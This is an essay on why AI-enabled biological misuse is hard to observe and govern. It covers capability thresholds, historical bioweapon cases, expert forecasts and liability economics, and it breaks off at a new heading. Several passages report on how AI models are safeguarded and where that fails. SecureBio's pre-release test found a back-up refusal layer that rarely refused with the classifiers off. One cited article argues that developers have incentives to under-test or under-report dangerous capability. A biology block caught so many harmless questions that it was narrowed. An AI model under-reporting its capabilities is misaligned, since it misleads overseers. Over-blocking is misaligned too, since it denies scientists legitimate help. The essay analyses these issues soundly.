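# Why biological misuse of AI is hard to observe and govern, and the case for capability evaluations and independent assessment

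## What biological misuse is and how AI models are checked for it

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of biological knowledge, materials or tools to cause serious harm. The worst example is a biological weapon, a disease-causing microbe or toxin that someone releases to sicken or kill. Intent separates misuse from natural outbreaks, such as when a virus passes from an animal to a farmer, and from laboratory accidents, in which a scientist doing legitimate work catches an infection or lets a sample escape. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, use "biosecurity" for the prevention of deliberate or unauthorised acts and "biosafety" for the prevention of accidents in legitimate research. In 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to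 develop, and the leading AI companies now run such tests before they release a model.

Much of the relevant biology is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Chan and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models trained on proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Knowing how viruses escape immunity helps vaccine makers prepare, but it would also interest someone who wanted to do harm. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that the abilities of its own products that help scientists reason over data and plan experiments could also help others recreate biological threats.

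Dual use makes it hard to infer a user's intent from a request. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to Bettelheim and Owens's *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026), two of these cases involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study its potential to cause a pandemic. Such work can have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic acknowledged that it is difficult to tell what users intend, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives.

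### Actors, tools and barriers

Individuals, organised groups and states would each gain something different from an AI model. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain mainly information and troubleshooting advice, while a lack of expertise and the physical work still hold that person back. A group can pool skills and equipment, so it can more readily turn better information into practical capacity. States already employ specialists, so a model adds proportionally less to their capabilities, though a modest improvement might matter more in absolute terms because they have advanced laboratories. Insiders are a separate worry because they already have authorised access and can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

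The AI comes in two kinds. General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain research papers, help plan experiments and write code. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models, and their makers are called frontier developers. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and they predict what a protein does or propose new sequences. One of them, Evo 2, was trained on roughly nine trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 advanced tools examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. A model is called open-weight if the public can download its parameters. Its maker can neither monitor how people use it nor withdraw it.

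Company checks deal mostly with language models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that training models to refuse and monitoring their use are common for language models but remain theoretical for biological models. One difficulty is defining a dangerous output when the model produces a biological sequence rather than text. The line between the two kinds of model is also blurring, because language models can now operate biological software as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

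Someone who understands in principle how to cause biological harm still needs materials, equipment, somewhere to work, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire by doing and seldom write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that carrying out the physical work remains a substantial obstacle. They also report a dissenting analysis, according to which the field overstates the tacit-knowledge barrier. OpenAI takes a position between the two, that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is a barrier but not an absolute one.

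Researchers therefore ask about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have, such as textbooks and a search engine. A model can produce a lot of dangerous-sounding biology and still provide little uplift if the same material is easy to find online or the person gets stuck on the lab work.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A company safety framework is a written policy in which a developer commits to certain precautions if its models gain certain capabilities. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Both link a capability threshold to a test, and the test result to a safeguard.

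A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which specified safeguards must be in place. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model.) A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop novel weapons.

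The test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do rather than what it is willing to do or what users have done with it. A model that refuses to answer scores badly however much it knows, so Anthropic ran many of its 2026 biology tests on a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to decline harmful requests. Some evaluations are sets of questions that a computer can mark, while others have experts or novices work with the model over hours or days. The results can still understate the danger because better prompting or further training might draw out abilities that the testers missed, so OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats them as a lower bound.

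A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use. Examples include refusal training and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Monitoring means watching users' activity to detect misuse and respond to it. OpenAI, for instance, combines automated detection with human reviewers, who can suspend an account and in egregious cases notify the police. Trusted access means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

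In such a framework, the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the scores and chooses the response. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders advises on whether a high-risk launch can go ahead, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision. The developer can also rewrite the policy. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among that summer's changes. California and the European Union now impose legal duties on parts of this process, but much of it is still voluntary oversight, meaning checks that a company sets for itself and may weaken or drop without legal penalty.

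### The precautionary decisions of 2025 and what followed

The frameworks had their first serious trial in biology in 2025, and in both of the main cases the tests were inconclusive. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had carried only the baseline level. Anthropic had not established that the new model needed ASL-3, but its policy required the upgrade if a model reached the threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on the key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

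ASL-3 added classifiers that check conversations in real time, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses in those classifiers, and more than a hundred security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic kept the option to relax these measures if later testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI followed within weeks, announcing in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach High capability in biology. It rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product to receive the classification, and said this meant the model can give novices meaningful assistance. OpenAI itself made a weaker claim, saying that it had no definitive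 evidence the model could do so and that it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Both companies made these decisions when their tests could no longer rule out that an AI model could help a novice build a weapon, not because they had found that one could. The choice makes sense if a missing safeguard could do far more harm than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary safeguard blocks some legitimate scientists and uses extra computing power, while a missing one might contribute to a catastrophe. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published praise for OpenAI's caution on its blog, *Risky Business*. The blog also raised questions that the classification left open, including how the company would vet researchers who needed fuller access and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user.

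In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It launched the public version, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, and by August it was narrowing the block, which had caught too many harmless questions. Anthropic was still uncertain in September, when it published its card for the 5.1 models. In the summary it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed assessment it writes that it is difficult to say so with full confidence and that it has taken the conservative view.

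Now that the novice threshold is treated as crossed, attention has moved to experts. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, citing a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only a specialist would catch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair, released on 9 November 2026, as two versions of a single underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is offered under a form of trusted access to organisations that apply through a verification programme, including one for the life sciences. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed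 it. The criticism is fair, because although Anthropic publishes numerical marks for some individual tests, someone at the company still has to judge whether a set of results amounts to "standing in for a world-leading specialist".

On 17 November, OpenAI launched two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, and similarly rated both High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a separate set of evaluations for the next level up, "Critical".

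SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also carried out an independent assessment of Astra. An independent assessment is an examination by a body that the developer does not control and that has enough access to reach its own findings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the team received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The team tested several versions with different safeguards switched on or off. With the outer layer of classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. SecureBio reported the weakness, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a back-up layer. Ordinary use would probably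 not have revealed the fault, because the outer layer hid it.

### The argument in six premises

The case for capability evaluations and independent assessment starts from weak governance, in which no outside body can require testing, verify its results or compel a response. The argument has six premises. Someone who accepts that biological misuse is a danger may still doubt that evaluations and assessment would help, for instance because test scores might be weak evidence of what people can do in a real laboratory.

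1. The harm can be very severe. A biological attack could injure or kill people on a scale that no later correction would undo.
2. The harm is hard to observe. Preparations for misuse can look like ordinary research, and the result can look like a natural outbreak.
3. Voluntary oversight depends on feedback and incentives that such harm does not supply. Companies learn from frequent, visible failures that cost them money or customers, and biological misuse offers few of these before it offers a disaster.
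4. Capability can be measured before harm occurs. A developer can test what a model enables people to do without waiting for anyone to attempt an attack.
5. The measurement is credible only if someone independent can check it. A developer that designs, runs and interprets its own tests has a commercial interest in the answer.
6. The measurement protects people only if it is tied to monitoring and access decisions. A score changes nothing until it affects who may use the model, for what, and under whose watch.

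## Why biological misuse is rare, severe and hard to observe

The second premise, that the harm is hard to observe, covers four problems. First, someone can gather materials and practise without attracting attention. Second, even when the work is visible, its purpose may not be, because so much biology is dual use. Third, after people fall ill, doctors may know which microbe is responsible without knowing whether it came from an animal, an accident or an attacker. Fourth, nobody can tell what an AI model enables people to do just by looking at it. A capability evaluation helps only with this fourth problem.

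### How past cases came to light

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, traces how the truth emerged. The first outside report appeared that October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring, which they had held for months without knowing what to look for, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site, Compound 19. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, Western intelligence had until then missed any clue that the Soviet Union was making material for biological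 weapons.

The tainted-meat story lasted more than a decade, partly because it was plausible. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the agencies' account. As late as 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He had some reason to be wary, since the US had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that accusation turned out to be unsubstantiated.

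In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the outbreak had come from a military facility. He had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and believed the army and the KGB had lied to him as well. Meselson could now take a team to the city, where they studied autopsy slides and mapped the victims' whereabouts. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility, and concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility and caused the outbreak.

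Sverdlovsk was an accident, but the purpose of the work that preceded it was hidden. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows defensive research, and it has no inspection system. According to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a committee of US agencies saw a high probability that the site still had an active weapons programme, while the State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but found too little evidence of current production. Much of the answer came from Ken Alibek, a defector and former deputy director of the Soviet biological warfare organisation Biopreparat. He said the programme was larger than even the Reagan administration had alleged. The United States learned the full extent of one major plant, in Kazakhstan, only when an American team visited in 1995.

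Investigators of a 1984 salmonella outbreak in Oregon quickly traced it to salad bars but took more than a year to prove that it was deliberate. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) describes how 751 people caught salmonella in and around the small town of The Dalles that autumn. At least 45 went to hospital, and nobody died. Health officials received the first reports on 17 September and closed the town's salad bars eight days later. They ruled out the water supply, a shared supplier and sick employees as the source, but could not explain the outbreak. The proof came only after a nearby religious commune had collapsed and the FBI could examine its clinic and laboratory. In October 1985 investigators seized a sample there that matched the outbreak strain. Members of the commune had contaminated the salad bars before a county election that they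 thought would affect their building plans.

In the summer of 1993, neighbours of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo complained about foul smells and a mist coming from its Tokyo headquarters. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) counts 118 complaints on 1 July alone. Aum refused to let officials inside. The officials collected fluid from the outside of the building, but they did not suspect a biological weapon and did not test the fluid for microbes. In March 1995 Aum released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and the police began to look into the group's past. The public learned in May 1996 that the mist had been an attempt to start an anthrax epidemic. Laboratory tests between 1999 and 2001, after the fluid had spent six years in a refrigerator, confirmed that it contained anthrax bacteria. A later survey of 39 local medical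 facilities found no sign that the attack had infected anyone.

It was clear within weeks that the anthrax letters of 2001 were an attack, but not who had sent them. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* describes how staff at the US Capitol opened a contaminated envelope on 15 October, two weeks after a report of the first cases in Florida, and how health agencies responded at once. The letters killed five people. The FBI spent about seven years looking for the sender, and its suspect, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider whose job gave him access to the material.

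| Case | How long recognition took | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk outbreak, 1979 | 13 years to an official admission, 15 to published proof | A change of government, then fieldwork |
| Soviet weapons programme | About 20 years from the 1972 treaty to an official admission | A defector and Yeltsin's admission |
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | About a year | A criminal investigation after the commune collapsed |
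| Tokyo anthrax release, 1993 | Nearly 3 years to public disclosure, 6 or more to laboratory confirmation | A police investigation that followed a different attack |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Weeks for the attack, about 7 years for a suspect | Diagnosed cases and an envelope, then a long forensic investigation |

Disease surveillance exposed a deliberate act only in the case of the anthrax letters. In the other cases, the truth came out through a political collapse, a defector or a criminal investigation, none of which a regulator can arrange. Aum's failed release became public because the group later killed people by other means, so a similar failure by a group that then gave up might still be unknown.

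Some of these delays would probably be shorter today. Sverdlovsk was a closed military area in a police state. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). Laboratories can also now read a microbe's genome far faster than they could in 1979 or 1993.

But identifying a microbe does not show where it came from. Dhawan and colleagues recount that an influenza virus reappeared in 1977 that closely resembled strains from around 1950, which suggested that a laboratory had stored it since then. Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea, and Western scientists avoided discussing it to protect cooperation during the Cold War. The laboratory explanation became widely accepted only in 2009–10. The origin of COVID-19 is still uncertain.

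Dhawan and colleagues also examined seven well-studied outbreaks linked to laboratories or vaccine production for signs that might help future investigators, such as unusual strains, odd geography and slow communication by governments. They found between 13 and 19 of these indicators in each outbreak, but they identified them in hindsight and offer them for generating hypotheses, not for establishing an origin. Even a reliable test for laboratory origin would not show whether a release was deliberate, because an accident and an attack with the same strain could look alike in the medical data. In Oregon and Tokyo, the evidence of intent came from investigating the people involved.

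### The comparison with cyber misuse

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, published in August 2026, argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software weaknesses put cyber risk at the top of the US government's AI agenda. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) also reports an AI safety expert's warning of a "Mythos" moment for biology.

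SecureBio's main point is that an AI model can find a software vulnerability, write code to exploit it and run the attack entirely inside a computer, while a biological attack still requires a person to obtain materials and work in a laboratory. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous capability to emerge gradually as models give people more help, with no single clear line that a model crosses. Testers can run a cyberattack on a practice network to see whether it works, but they cannot let anyone carry out a biological attack, so they have to use substitutes such as written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and expert judgement.

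Biological and cyber misuse differ less in how hard it is to observe preparation, intent and origin. In 2020, intruders whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence entered government networks through an update to SolarWinds software and went unnoticed for about nine months. Identifying who carried out a cyberattack can be as difficult as tracing an outbreak. A would-be biological attacker may also have to order DNA, buy equipment or find a laboratory. The need for this physical work makes biological danger harder to measure in a model, but it gives the authorities extra chances to notice preparations and can make an attack easier to interrupt.

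SecureBio also describes biological risks as inherently self-replicating and favouring the attacker. That is true of some contagious diseases, but toxins do not reproduce, and anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Self-replication is also not unique to biology, since some computer viruses spread across the world in hours. A sounder distinction is that engineers can usually repair the damage from a software attack with patches and backups, while deaths in an epidemic are irreversible.

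The response to Mythos was also disorderly, even though the warning signs were clearer. SecureBio says cybersecurity experts had warned for years that such capabilities were coming. Yet when Anthropic released Fable to the public, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio concludes that governments need independent tests and clear procedures before something similar happens in biology. It carries out such tests, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the episode supports its claim that officials had to improvise.

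### What forecasters expect

Because there are so few attacks to count, researchers have asked experts to estimate how likely a disaster is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

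The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required companies that make DNA to check customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar answers to the capability questions.

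Conditional forecasts of this kind do not isolate the effect of AI. A world in which AI matches top virologists by early 2026 probably differs in other ways too, and respondents may have taken those differences into account. A later survey by the same institute counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks as "human-caused", so its figures are not estimates of terrorism alone.

The survey also showed that experts can badly misjudge a tool's capability. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but by April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already could.

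*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a follow-up with 77 forecasters, after o3 had reached that level. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, although the experts' earlier conditional answers implied that it would move towards 1.5%. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the follow-up had different participants and a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, people may react less to a capability once it exists than they expected to when it was hypothetical, or they may have learned that a high test score means less than they had supposed.

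This time the forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory trial, and after they learned the result, their median risk estimate fell to 0.2%. In the first round, a quarter of respondents had put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a two-hundredfold difference. This spread makes the median a poor basis for any policy that depends on its exact value.

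*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead uses a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgement. The model covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimated harm is about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The uncertainty is again high, but the calculation shows that a risk of around 1% a year can matter a great deal even if nobody dies in most years, because a single epidemic might kill more than a million people.

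### How much fifty clean years can rule out

The absence of a catastrophic attack is weaker evidence that the risk is small than it may seem. If the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the probability of going *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest annual probability compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is 5.8% for fifty years. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three divides three by the number of years and gives 6%.

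Fifty years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out an annual risk of nearly 6%, or about one catastrophe every 17 years. This is an upper limit, and the true risk could be far lower. Such a record also does little to distinguish between the forecasts above. It would have an 86% chance of occurring if the annual risk were 0.3%, and a 47% chance if the risk were 1.5%. Ruling out an annual risk of 0.3% at the same level of confidence would take about a thousand years without a catastrophe.

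The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful if AI is changing it. If we count only two years in which highly capable models have been available, the upper limit is 78% a year, so we can learn almost nothing from that record. The 1977 influenza might also count as an event if "human-caused" includes accidents, although estimates of its death toll vary widely. A single event in fifty years would raise the upper limit to about 9.1%. Deciding whether to count it requires knowing the outbreak's origin, which took scientists three decades to work out.

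### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that the recorded attacks have killed few people. Aum's release killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The Oregon poisonings killed nobody either, and the anthrax letters killed five people. The argument that an attack could kill millions therefore rests on natural pandemics and estimates of what future attackers might do. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe.

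Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that successfully developing bioweapons depends on tacit skills, teamwork and good management, which even well-funded programmes struggled to maintain. Secrecy makes this harder because people who have to hide their work cannot easily share what they learn. Concealment makes misuse hard to detect, but it may also make it more likely to fail.

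*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) applied the sceptical case to language models by reviewing four studies of whether they help people plan biological attacks. One, in which small groups of students used chatbots, suggested that the models could help but did not compare them with an ordinary internet search. Studies by the research organisation RAND, with 45 participants, and by OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison and found no significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without fully publishing its methods. Peppin and colleagues noted that the last three studies all involved the same contractor, and that none followed the steps from information to an actual weapon. They concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular alarm, though they did not rule out danger from future models.

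They also found biological AI models brittle and of limited use to an attacker. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in a 2025 report that the tools then available could not design a new virus from scratch.

Later evidence has weakened two of these points. For work on a computer, a language model now offers more than a little beyond an internet search. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, found that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several tests of biological tasks, and consistently did better than people with only internet search. Biological AI models are also less limited than they were. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. This shows that AI can help create a new virus, but not that a novice could make one or that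 the result would be dangerous to people.

It is less clear who could carry out an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, says that capabilities once confined to state programmes are becoming available to new actors (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). Some people may already be interested. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that in the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September, users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026). But building a working weapon takes much more than asking a chatbot for help.

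The sceptics' point about physical work has held up best. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial, found that models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures, though they may have helped a little along the way. The trial used models from summer 2025, and today's are considerably stronger. Even so, a 2026 article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

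## Why voluntary oversight is weakest against hidden and severe harm

Companies often take precautions that the law doesn't require, because an accident would bring lawsuits, drive away customers or upset their staff. The third premise is that these motives weaken when the harm is far larger than a company could pay for and investigators may never trace it to the company's product. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when the threat of lawsuits is enough to make people careful and when society should set safety rules in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

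Shavell compared liability with regulation, and voluntary oversight is neither. But a company that nobody checks in advance has few legal reasons to take care other than the prospect of paying damages afterwards. Voluntary oversight therefore relies heavily on liability, and is weaker where liability fails.

### Shavell's conditions applied to AI

The condition about knowledge favours leaving decisions to companies. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) describes a regulator that cannot see how dangerous each firm is and therefore sets one standard for all. The safer firms then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. A firm that expects to pay for harm, however, can match its precautions to its own risk. An AI developer similarly knows its model, safeguards and customers better than a regulator does, and can test the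 model before outsiders see it.

This advantage has limits. Governments may have intelligence about people seeking biological weapons that they do not share with companies. Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. Firms that underestimate the danger then take even less care than they would under weak liability alone. A developer also knows what its model can do only if it tests the model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) suggest that companies have an incentive to test too little or under-report their findings, because a worrying result brings extra safety work.

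The condition is therefore a good reason to let companies design their own safeguards, but not to let them keep the test results to themselves. If regulators could see those results, they could also set stricter requirements for more dangerous models instead of applying one standard to all.

However, Shavell's encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) describes a "judgment-proof problem", in which a firm that could not pay in full for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it and too much reason to engage in risky activities. A loss of ten times its assets is no worse for the firm than a loss of exactly its assets, since it goes bankrupt either way. A biological catastrophe could easily cause damage on that scale. Even a company with a very high share price might be unable to pay, because the price would probably collapse once the company's role became known.

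The company might also never face a claim. Shavell notes that those who cause health and environmental harm often escape lawsuits because the harm is hard to trace or is spread across many victims. With AI, investigators would have to show that an outbreak was deliberate, find the attacker, recover the attacker's exchanges with the model and establish that the model's help made a difference. A court would then have to hold the company responsible for a user's crime. In the Oregon and anthrax-letter cases, one of these steps alone took a year or more. A company that runs its model on its own servers may have records that help investigators, but the maker of an open-weight model has none if the attacker ran the model on a private computer.

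Economists usually propose raising the damages for injurers who are caught to make up for those who escape. If courts catch only 30% of injurers, damages of about 3.3 times the harm (1/0.3) restore the right incentive on average. But this does not work if a company could not pay even the ordinary damages.

Administrative costs partly favor liability, especially when harm is rare, because courts need to act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to inspect companies all the time. But lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. And because there are only about a dozen leading AI developers, a regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect than in most industries.

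Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His model usually favours combining regulation with liability. But if a lawsuit is unlikely enough or the firm's assets are small enough, liability adds nothing, because no firm does more than the regulation requires.

### A worked example

In Shavell's model, society wants to minimise spending on precautions plus expected harm, or *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm if the accident happens. A company that cares only about money instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that it is held liable for the harm and *y* is its assets. The formula uses the smaller of *h* and *y* because the company cannot pay more than it has.

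Suppose a biological attack would cause $1 trillion of harm, the company has $100 billion in assets, and there is a 30% chance that investigators trace the harm to the company and make it pay. If the attack happens, the company's expected liability is 30% of $100 billion, or $30 billion. A $50 million safeguard would reduce the probability of the attack by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is worth $100 million to society ($1 trillion divided by 10,000), which is twice the safeguard's cost, but only $3 million to the company ($30 billion divided by 10,000). The company would therefore lose $47 million by adopting the safeguard.

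Fixing only one of the two problems does not change the company's decision:

| Company's assets | Chance of having to pay | Expected liability if the attack happens | Value of the safeguard to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 30% | $30 billion | $3 million |
| $100 billion | 100% | $100 billion | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 30% | $300 billion | $30 million |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $1 trillion | $100 million |

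Even if a company could pay for all the harm, the $50 million safeguard would pay for itself only if the company faced at least a 50% chance of having to pay.

Compulsory insurance could help cover claims that a company could not pay itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI. An insurer that charges more for riskier behaviour makes the company pay now for a possible future loss. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay. In the example, if a policy covered the full $1 trillion, the safeguard would save the company $30 million in premiums. That is still less than the safeguard costs, because insurance does not make harm easier to trace. The insurer would also have to set its prices with almost no data on past losses.

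The example is simplified. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of an attack, and real attacks could cause anything from no harm to far more than $1 trillion. The example leaves out fines, prison sentences, reputation and the possibility that managers do not want to contribute to mass deaths, all of which would make a company more careful. It also leaves out that the safeguard blocks some scientists' legitimate questions, which would make it less valuable to society. The example shows only that a safeguard can be well worth having and still be a bad investment for the company paying for it.

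### Competition and missing feedback

Competition can make a safeguard even more expensive for the company that adopts it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that when one company weakens its standards, market pressure pushes others to follow. A company that delays a release for a month to improve its safeguards may lose customers to a rival. Society loses much less, because those customers still get a similar product. The delay may also achieve little, since a malicious user can switch to the rival's model. Each company can then argue, sometimes correctly, that holding back alone would accomplish nothing.

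Companies also get little feedback about whether their precautions work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries gradually improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harm would leave little opportunity to do the same. If the safeguard in the example reduced the annual probability of an attack by 1 in 10,000, it would prevent one attack every 10,000 years on average. A company would almost certainly see no attack the next year whether it kept the safeguard or dropped it.

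Most of the feedback companies get is about safeguards that block too much. Anthropic, for example, soon began to narrow its block on biology queries to Claude Fable 5 because the block also caught harmless questions. That may well have been the right decision. But scientists complain when a model refuses to help them, while someone planning an attack has no reason to report that the safeguards are too weak. Over time, a company that responds sensibly to complaints could end up with safeguards that are too loose. Monitoring gives companies some evidence of attempted misuse, as in the cases Anthropic disclosed in September, but only of the attempts they detect.

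### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

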